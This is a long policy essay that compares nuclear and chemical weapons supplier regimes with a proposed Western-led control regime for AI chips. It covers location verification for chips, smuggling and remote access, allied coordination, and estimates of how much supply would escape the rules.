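Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, argues against supply controls in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He contends that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-type gas centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. Kemp also interviewed the technical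 directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Many or most developing countries could arguably now gather the same resources. Technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary engineering improved while the centrifuge stayed the same.

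Enriching uranium for a bomb came to require far fewer people and much less space. The American wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak and covered forty-four acres. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, according to a passage by Kemp quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

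Other specialists emphasise how much foreign help real weapons programmes have used. David Albright, an American analyst of nuclear programmes, writes in *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2001) that most states seeking nuclear weapons had to acquire key equipment, materials and technology abroad. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes states' known diversions of civilian imports to weapons programmes as failures of export control. Kemp also co-wrote *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), which traces the centrifuge's spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

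The main question is whether these states bought abroad because they had to or because it was quicker. Albright's cases don't show which, because a state that could have built its own centrifuges might still have preferred to buy them. Several of the countries that Kemp cites as having developed centrifuges independently, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong industries and never built a bomb, so their success is weak evidence of what Libya could have done. A history of centrifuge programmes also leaves out any state that never started one because the equipment seemed too hard to get.

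Even if Kemp is right that almost any state could eventually build a centrifuge, controls could still affect how long it takes. Kemp partly accepted this in the interview with MIT News. In Kemp's view, the hard part is running a research and development programme, and Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have been held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. Barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. This resembles the absorption argument about the Soviet Union, except that Kemp treats controls and poor organisation as reinforcing each other.

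Pakistan needed about nine years to get from the stolen centrifuge designs, which Khan passed on in 1974, to weapons-grade uranium, although it could buy many of the parts openly. A chronology in Koch's *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014) dates the decision to start the programme to 1972, the production of highly enriched uranium to 1983 and a bomb that aircraft could carry to 1986. The chronology does not show how much of the nine years resulted from refused exports and how much from ordinary engineering problems.

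### Statistical studies of weapons programmes

Statistical studies could in principle separate the effect of controls from other influences. Koch, a political scientist, studied every country from 1939 using event history models, which estimate how various conditions change the chance that something happens in a given year. In these models, a nuclear-armed rival or earlier experience with reactors had the greatest effect on whether a government started a weapons programme.

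Whether a government later sped up its programme depended mainly on domestic institutions. Governments with an independent nuclear agency were more likely to accelerate, and those with weak civilian control over the military were less likely to. A slow programme therefore does not necessarily show that export controls worked. Pakistan, for example, slowed its programme in 1989 because its leaders thought they had enough to deter an attack, and possibly also to reassure the United States.

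*Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (Petrovics 2018) analyses more than 8,000 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1945 and 2012. It recommends reducing states' demand for nuclear weapons rather than their capability to build them, because a policy's success depends most on how it affects the target's sense of security. But this study examines inducements and pressure in general, and Koch's main results concern rivalry, experience and institutions. Neither estimates how many years supply controls add to a weapons programme.

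It would be hard to estimate how much nuclear supplier controls delayed weapons programs. The main suppliers tightened their rules for most buyers at about the same time, first in the 1970s and again in 1992, so a researcher would struggle to separate the effect of the rules from other changes in those years. Suppliers also refuse exports most often to the states that try hardest to get a bomb, so refusals could correlate with faster progress even if each one caused a delay.

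Controls may also have side effects that shorten the delay. According to the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?*, Daniel Salisbury finds in a chapter of *Atomic Backfires* (edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics) that controls can encourage states to make parts at home, improve their illicit buying and move closer to less scrupulous suppliers. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, concludes that the usual non-proliferation tools have little effect on newer suppliers such as North Korea, although they sometimes slow a programme or raise its cost.

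On this evidence, supply controls probably delay states with weak engineering organisations much more than states that can run a long research programme. Nobody has reliably estimated either effect in years.

### Iraq, Libya and Syria

The evidence on chemical weapons is even thinner. The Arms Control Association calls the Australia Group's effectiveness "difficult to gauge definitively", and members' own assurances that the group impedes weapons programmes are weak evidence.

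Iraq is the best-documented case because inspectors had access to its officials and some of its records. Export controls caused shortages and raised the prices Iraq paid, but there appears to be no published estimate of the total extra cost.

Iraq's output of chemical agents roughly doubled after Western governments began restricting sales, from less than 250 tonnes a year from 1981 to 1984 to an average of about 475 tonnes a year from 1985 to 1990. But Iraq was fighting a long war and had only just begun large-scale production when the controls started, so output might have risen even faster without them.

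The evidence from Libya concerns quality. West German intelligence reported makeshift methods at the Rabta plant. Libya may have used them because it had lost its foreign suppliers, but weak engineering would have produced the same result. The two causes are as hard to separate as they are in the Soviet case.

The chemical stockpile Syria declared in 2013 shows that export controls did not stop its programme. The public record does not show whether they made it slower or more expensive.

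The small number of states with chemical weapons is also weak evidence of how much delay the controls bought. Kemp told MIT News that other countries had shunned the few dictators who built such weapons and that the dictators' regimes had collapsed, which left few states interested in trying. If he is right, low demand explains some of the restraint that the Australia Group's members might credit to their controls.

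### When leaked goods become capability

Leaks matter most when a small amount is enough. A Soviet designer needed only one set of documents on the F-18's radar, so halving the number of stolen documents might achieve nothing if that set still got through. A weapons factory, by contrast, needed a steady supply of circuits. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought trading companies might be shipping as many as 100 million integrated circuits a year to the Soviet bloc. If a regime halves a flow like that and the target cannot make up the difference, it can build only half as many devices with the imported parts.

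Machines fall in between, because they can produce for years but need maintenance. Suppose a machine lasts ten years with the manufacturer's support and three without it. A buyer cut off from spare parts and service then needs more than three times as many machines over time to keep a production line running. This is a reason to control parts and servicing even after the machines have leaked.

A country's know-how determines whether it can stop depending on technology that leaks through export controls. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they included the American part number in their own. But the Pentagon expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master the steps used to make the chips. The Pentagon predicted that these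 delays would widen the Western lead again.

The value of a delay also depends on how fast the technology improves, because the leader keeps advancing while others catch up. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, a country five years behind can fit about one-sixth as many on a chip as the leader, and a country eleven years behind about one forty-fifth as many.

A centrifuge from the 1960s, by contrast, can still enrich uranium for a bomb. A state that gets one working ten years late then has the full capability, so the controls have only delayed it by ten years. That delay can still be valuable if other governments use it to persuade the state not to build a bomb.

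A lead in advanced technology matters less when older technology is good enough for the weapon. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that the Soviet Union was years behind in microelectronics, but rated several of the technologies in Soviet tanks, artillery and anti-aircraft missiles as roughly equal to the West's or slightly better.

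## What a chip regime begun by the West would cover today

AI chips improve and multiply so quickly that a short delay can leave a country far behind. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If two countries' capacity grows at that rate, the one two years behind has about one-eleventh as much as the other.

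The United States and the allies whose firms help make advanced AI chips would found the proposed supplier regime. Members would sell these chips only as governed chips, meaning chips whose hardware or firmware (the low-level software built into a device) supports checks on where they are or how they are used. China, which makes its own AI chips, would be outside the regime at first.

As of early December 2026, no group of states has agreed to such a rule. The United States has export controls, the Netherlands and Japan have narrower ones, and an American bill would require some way of checking where exported chips have gone.

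### How a chip can show where it is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond, there and back, must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer, unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

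A governed chip could also report on its use, for example how long it has been running and how many other chips it is connected to. Its firmware could impose limits, such as disabling the chip after a licence expires or preventing it from joining a cluster above a certain size. So far American lawmakers and companies have concentrated on location.

Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, already has a tool for locating them, called Fleet Intelligence. It uses operating data from the servers and the timing of their replies, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the processors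 that do most AI work, out of the millions it has sold.

Nvidia has given no start date for its location verification tool, and the best expected accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The accuracy figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which studied the method in *Tracking AI Chips*. Twenty miles is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not to identify a building, so someone would still have to visit. Nvidia plans to continue its own checks at customers' sites.

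The chip industry has disputed whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later supports Foster's account, at least for customers who cooperate. A smuggler would disconnect the chip, and the tool would then show that it had stopped reporting but not where it was.

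Selling chips only to buyers who accept such checks would be conditional supply, the approach of the nuclear suppliers. American policy towards China has mostly been denial. Applications to sell controlled chips there have generally faced a "presumption of denial", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that covers events up to January 2025. Nvidia's new requirement combines the two approaches, because buyers in other countries must accept checks intended to keep the chips from China. A chip regime would have to decide whether Chinese companies could buy governed chips on the same terms as everyone else. If they could not, the regime would still be based on denial, though with better enforcement.

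### The five main suppliers

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but depends on factories, machines and memory from other countries. This supply chain suggests a founding group of five. The table lists legal powers as CSIS described them in early 2025.

| Supplier | What it contributes | What its law allows |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Design of the leading AI chips; chipmaking equipment | Control lists, restrictions on named buyers and on particular uses, limits on what Americans may do abroad, and re-export control |
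| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon | National controls on unlisted goods for reasons of public security; no restrictions on named buyers except through sanctions |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment from firms such as Tokyo Electron | National controls under a 1949 trade law; restrictions on named buyers only over weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
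| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips; some chipmaking equipment | National control lists, limited restrictions on named buyers, and a separate law against transferring industrial technology |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of most advanced AI chips | National control lists, limited restrictions on named buyers, and separate rules against helping China's chip industry |

ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government has far more influence than the country's size suggests. CSIS also counts Germany among the countries that control a critical part of the supply chain, and Germany might belong in the founding group too.

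All these governments can put AI chips or chipmaking machines on their national control lists. They could therefore agree on a common list without new laws, and in principle each could make location checks a condition of its licences.

None of the allies has a meaningful equivalent of American re-export control, and an export control list is easy to get round without it. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms legally moved production of the chemicals to their Korean subsidiaries.

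The Wassenaar Arrangement, the obvious existing forum, would be poorly suited to the regime. Adding an item to its list takes up to three years and needs Russia's consent, and its founding document rules out measures aimed at any one state. Some like-minded members have instead begun to harmonise controls informally, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

### What the allies have agreed to

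In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. An American official told Reuters at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join. The Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached a deal with the United States early in 2023, and both announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March.

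Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, which gave Chinese firms months to stock up. According to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

The two countries also agreed to less than the United States had imposed on its own firms. Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export administration, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal left three gaps:

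- Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories to make advanced chips.
- Neither government would restrict sales to particular Chinese companies, as the United States does with its Entity List.
- Neither would specifically control sales to Chinese firms that were trying to build chipmaking equipment of their own.

The United States has tried to close such gaps with re-export controls, including the foreign direct product rule. In December 2024 it extended that rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip, and it counted chips made on American machines as American-origin. CSIS concluded that this took in "effectively all chips on earth". Countries with equivalent controls can be exempt, which gives governments a reason to adopt them.

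Coordination therefore rests partly on agreement and partly on the reach of American law. The burden is also uneven. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) describes how the controls caused controversy in Tokyo in 2023, when some politicians and business leaders feared that they would provoke China and hurt Japanese firms with many Chinese customers. China has threatened retaliation, and since 2020 it has passed at least five laws that strengthen its economic weapons, including a counterpart to the Entity List. Park argues that the United States should acknowledge its allies' losses and offset them. Reports that the Trump administration was divided over Nvidia's sales to China have made the administration's requests to allies less credible.

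### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may soon put more pressure on the allies. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to attach three export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and that China's government denounced the move. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

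*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed and that congressional leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill. As of 4 December, the final text had not appeared and none of the three bills was law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure.

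The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also deals with Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and would give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. In negotiations, lawmakers softened a ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so that ASML would need American permission to service them. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

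Only the Chip Security Act would move towards governed chips, and it might not require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year, but the mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. The department could therefore comply by sending auditors to count chips. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so owners could prepare for a visit. The worry is reasonable, although the department could write stricter rules than the bill requires.

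### Lawful sales to China

Sales under licence, the first of the five routes of leakage, have nearly stopped. American officials still decide case by case whether to let China buy Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, but Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences. It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to Faisal.

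Chips just below the thresholds on a control list have been a bigger leak than licensed sales. After October 2022, Nvidia sold China slightly slower chips that the control list did not cover. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later judged these chips nearly as good for training AI models, and the United States restricted them in October 2023. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had access to one of them, the H800, which it used to train its R1 model. R1's release in January 2025 helped cause a 3.1% fall in an American stock index in one day.

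American policy on lawful sales could change again. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, and says a middle course is more likely than either.

### Smuggled chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

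Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to hide such shipments from the Malaysian authorities. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the $3.2 billion gap suggests smuggling without proving it. The gap also leaves out smuggling through other countries.

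Smuggling and renting can involve the same company. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials have investigated whether it also smuggled chips into China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

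If that is right, closing both routes completely would cut China's capacity by almost half. If that capacity were growing at the world rate, doubling every seven months, the loss would set China back by a little under seven months. If it were doubling only once a year, the setback would be nearly a year. But the immediate loss would be smaller, because better enforcement does not remove smuggled chips already in China.

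### Chips that China rents abroad

A Chinese company that rents computing in Malaysia or Singapore can use chips that never enter China. Until recently this was a gap in the American rules, much like a dual-use good missing from a control list. On 19 November 2026 the United States brought in a rule that, according to BIS (2026), should stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

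The details come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American law firm's analysis. Anyone who exports or resells advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

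The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. Operators must add up the computing at linked data centres, so they cannot report one large cluster as several small ones. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It would be awkward to train one large model this way, but the chips could readily run many copies of a finished one.

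The rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre that bought chips for local customers may need a licence to transfer them to Chinese ones. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS thus relies largely on operators' need for the next generation of chips to make them comply.

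The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempts many American-owned buyers there. It also keeps re-export controls on advanced chips worldwide. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable. Nvidia supports legislation that would explicitly authorise the remote-access rules, making them harder to challenge in court.

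It is too early to know how much renting the rule will stop. The rule depends on what sellers know about their customers, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary just as Iraq bought precursors through brokers.

### Chips already in use

Most AI chips now in data centres were shipped without any requirement to report their location. A regime that governed only new chips would miss them, but their share of the world's computing capacity would soon shrink. If that capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip were governed, the old chips' share would fall to 30% after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three, even if none were retired.

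A delayed start would be damaging for the same reason. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act this month and the Commerce Department took the full year to act, chips added during the wait would then make up about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. Some of them would stay in the United States, where the bill does not apply, but many would go abroad without a required check.

Software can reduce the problem, since Fleet Intelligence already works on chips in the field, but limits that depend on special hardware cannot work on chips made without it.

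### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. Together, these gaps mean Huawei produces roughly 25 times less total computing power, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. They expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030, but think it is unlikely to catch up because export controls restrict its fastest ways to expand.

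Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to assess Huawei's flagship AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, so the main constraint is a shortage of good chips.

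On the first estimate, Huawei makes about 4% of the two companies' combined output of computing power. Other firms on both sides also make AI chips, but China is the only country outside the likely founding group that makes comparable chips in quantity. A regime of the five suppliers might therefore cover roughly 95% of supply at the start. China would become an outside supplier only if it had chips to spare for export.

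With coverage that high, enforcement matters more than recruiting more members. If Huawei makes 4% of the supply and the members make 96%, leakage of only about 1/24 of the members' output, measured by computing power, would equal Huawei's entire production. Leakage may already have reached that level. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips provide almost half of China's AI computing power, with the rest coming from both Chinese-made chips and chips that China bought legally.

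## Whether the precedents support starting with the West

Each of the older supplier regimes began with a few exporters and later admitted more. Supporters of a Western chip regime can cite this record as a reason not to wait for China. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The founders control enough of the supply for their rules to matter.
2. Leakage stays low enough for the regime's purpose.
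3. Outside suppliers join before their own output matters, or else stay marginal.
4. Partial coverage is worth having in the meantime.

The older regimes met these conditions unevenly. CoCom's members made most of the advanced technology that the Soviet Union wanted, but a good deal of it reached the Soviet Union anyway. The Australia Group began without India, Egypt and Singapore, which supplied much of what Iraq bought. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China only after China had helped Pakistan with its nuclear program. Whether a chip regime would do better depends on how the supply of chips differs from the supply of these earlier technologies, and on what the regime's founders want from it.

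### Three plans for a Western start

Kevin Wolf, the former export official, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at CSET, proposed a new export control regime in the article *COCOM's daughter?* (2022), published in May, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They thought the response to the invasion had removed an old obstacle. American allies had long maintained that their laws let them control little beyond the existing regimes' lists, but after the invasion they changed those laws to restrict trade with Russia and Belarus.

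Wolf and Weinstein feared that this cooperation would weaken unless governments wrote it into law. They saw little hope in the existing groups, where Russia could veto changes. Under their plan, the allies would first sign a document recording the controls they had already imposed on Russia. They would then restrict exports of unlisted goods to military users in countries under arms embargoes.

Their plan is strongest on what members would gain. Members would trade sensitive goods with one another more freely, and most American re-export controls would no longer apply to their exports. These benefits could persuade outsiders to accept strict rules, as the theory of admitting states in sequence requires. In return, each member would need the legal power to restrict trade with particular countries, including China, and would have to hire more technical staff.

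The allies have not gone that far. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes the controls that some Wassenaar members adopted outside the arrangement in 2024 as an early step toward a new regime. But in early 2025 the Netherlands and Japan still had little power to restrict named buyers. Wolf and Weinstein also left open which countries should belong to the regime. They wanted it to cover human rights and supply chains as well as security, which would give its members more to disagree about.

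Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, from an American forum on law and security, proposes a narrower "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which would begin with chipmaking equipment. Its best argument is that a standing group could apply a new control in every member country on the same day. After the American deal with the Dutch and Japanese in 2023, Chinese firms stockpiled older Dutch lithography machines, which needed no licence until September 2024. They have used these machines to make more advanced chips than a single pass would allow, by printing each pattern in several passes.

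The proposal combines incentives with threats. A trade agreement already obliges Taiwan to adopt the American re-export rule in exchange for better access to the American market. The STRIDE Act, which a House committee advanced in April 2026, would require the State Department to seek common controls with other allies. The MATCH Act would threaten those that refused.

The Dutch cabinet opposes the MATCH Act as an infringement of sovereignty. Since April, Chinese rules have also let the government forbid companies operating in China from complying with foreign controls it considers unjustified. ASML could therefore have to break either American or Chinese law, much as Dresser's French subsidiary faced conflicting American and French law in 1982. Just Security argues that if the allies adopted the same controls, the United States would not need to impose its own on their firms. That would resolve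 the dispute among the allies, but China could still retaliate.

The most ambitious plan comes from O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*. Its members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate their own most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes.
- They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer countries, through cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash.
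- They would stop states outside the agreement from undercutting it, partly by denying them chips and cloud computing.

This plan might at first look much like CoCom, but most states willing to accept the whole package could join. Each government would apply common standards through its own laws. International experts and other members would check its work, and a government that broke the rules could lose access to chips. The plan offers outsiders more than the other two do, and also binds the founders. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody knows how well checks built into chips would withstand a well-resourced adversary, and that governments may be lenient with their own leading companies.

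Some evidence suggests that outsiders will join an American-led group. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January. But neither is a main supplier of AI chips, so this is weak evidence about whether a rival producer would join.

### The case against a formal bloc

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno advise the United States not to create a new CoCom. They accept that the United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chip technology. But they object that the allies have much more to lose than CoCom's members did, and less reason to bear the loss.

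Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and several other critical minerals, and has repeatedly restricted their export to retaliate against American controls. The Soviet Union threatened Western Europe directly, but the Netherlands and Germany face no comparable threat from China. South Korea and Taiwan are closer to China, but both worry about provoking it.

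A formal regime would force these governments to choose sides in public. Lind and Mastanduno think South Korea might refuse to join, and the United States would then have to punish an ally to enforce the controls. Even in 1949, with less trade at stake and a clearer threat, several European governments would join CoCom only if their membership stayed secret. Lind and Mastanduno would keep controls few and selective and avoid using re-export control against allies.

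Recent events support their doubts about solidarity. In February 2026 China imposed sanctions on 40 Japanese firms, and leaders of the G7 and the Quad responded with statements of concern, according to *From CoCom to Collapse*, an article in the student journal SAIS Observer. The article adds that the American share of world output has fallen from nearly 40% in 1960 to under 26%, so the United States has relatively less to offer its partners as compensation.

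Lind and Mastanduno's other main argument is that China absorbs foreign technology far better than the Soviet Union did. They point to solar panels and batteries, where Chinese firms learned the technology and then came to dominate the world market. Advanced chips have proved harder. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, packs transistors about half as densely as its Taiwanese rival TSMC, and expects the gap to last until at least 2030. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

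Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that scarcity may speed up Chinese innovation. DeepSeek's efficient models are reasonable evidence of this for software, but the output of Chinese chip factories does not yet show a similar effect.

The disagreement is partly about how formal the arrangement should be. CoCom had no treaty and met in private, and six governments could likewise agree on a short list of chips and machines without announcing a bloc or naming China. That would answer much of the case against a formal regime, but China might still retaliate because it would know the list was aimed at it.

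### How much of the supply the founders would govern

The ungoverned share of supply is (1 − c) + cl, where c is the members' share of world output and l is the fraction of their output that escapes the rules. The calculation below counts one year's new chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. It rests on five assumptions:

- Chinese firms make 2 million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 in 2026. In the first half of the year Huawei had 28% of China's market and Nvidia 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). If Chinese firms sold the other 38% too, and their chips were as powerful as Huawei's, the total would be 880,000 × 66/28, or about 2.1 million. Some of those chips are probably foreign or weaker, so 2 million may be too high.
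- Members make 36 million. Epoch AI expects 23 million from Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If Nvidia also makes 60% of this year's output, the world makes about 38 million, and members make all but 2 million of that.
- Smugglers take 4% of members' output. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, or 3.9% of a world total of 17.1 million.
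- Every chip that members sell is a governed chip, and nobody disables the checks.
- Members' output stays the same when Chinese output rises.

| Chinese output | Members' share of supply (c) | Made outside the regime (1 − c) | Smuggled (cl) | Ungoverned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 94.7% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 4 million (doubled) | 90.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% | 13.6% |
| 8 million (quadrupled) | 81.8% | 18.2% | 3.3% | 21.5% |

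Members would still control almost four-fifths of new supply even if Chinese output quadrupled. On these figures, the founders of a chip regime would control enough supply for their rules to matter.

The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with Epoch AI giving a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. At the upper figure, leakage would be 9.4% and the ungoverned share about 14%, even with no increase in Chinese output. An error in the smuggling estimate could therefore matter as much as a doubling of Chinese production.

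The assumption that members' output stays fixed is too pessimistic. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. If the members' total output quadrupled along with China's, the ungoverned share would stay at about 9%.

A governed chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia stays under the regime's checks, but China still gets to use it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips it rents abroad. If smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of that, as Grunewald estimates, they come to about 1.4 million. Subtracting the 660,000 smuggled chips leaves roughly 700,000 rented ones, or another 4% of world capacity.

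The next table therefore assumes that 4% of members' output is smuggled into China and another 4% serves Chinese customers abroad. It leaves out lawful sales to China and assumes that China exports none of its own chips.

| Chinese output | Smuggled or rented | China's total access | Share of world output | Part of China's access that perfect enforcement would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2.9 million | 4.9 million | 13% | 59% |
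| 4 million | 2.9 million | 6.9 million | 17% | 42% |
| 8 million | 2.9 million | 10.9 million | 25% | 26% |

The first row is close to other estimates of China's share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11%, measured by the electrical power of the chips, and ChinaTalk's 2.8 million would be 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk gives for the world's leading chip designers. But both estimates are shares of the chips in use rather than of one year's output.

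Together, the two tables show that if Chinese output quadrupled, the members would still control most of the world's new chips, but even perfect enforcement would cut China's supply by only about a quarter.

### How many chips leak and how long they last

Soviet missile designers needed only a few American bearing grinders, but training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, and running it for many users takes more. A chip regime can therefore leak some of its members' chips to the target and still leave it far behind in total computing power.

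However, the losses so far are large. If one training run needs 50,000 H100s, an invented but plausible number, 660,000 smuggled chips would be enough for thirteen runs at once. Those chips are spread among many buyers, and a buyer cannot easily combine chips in different cities. Even so, controls that leak this much cannot stop China from training advanced models, though they may limit how many it trains and how widely it can use them.

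Chipmaking machines are closer to the Soviet grinders, because a lithography machine can print chips for years. China's stockpile of older Dutch machines may therefore be more valuable than smuggled chips bought for the same amount. A regime that tracked every chip but neglected those machines would repeat one of CoCom's most damaging mistakes.

Galeev and Sastry blame many of CoCom's failures on the fact that it couldn't track goods after they left the factory. They favour a registry of exported AI chips, an idea they credit to Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird. Location checks would help keep the registry accurate, because an owner who resold a chip would have to explain why it had moved or stopped responding.

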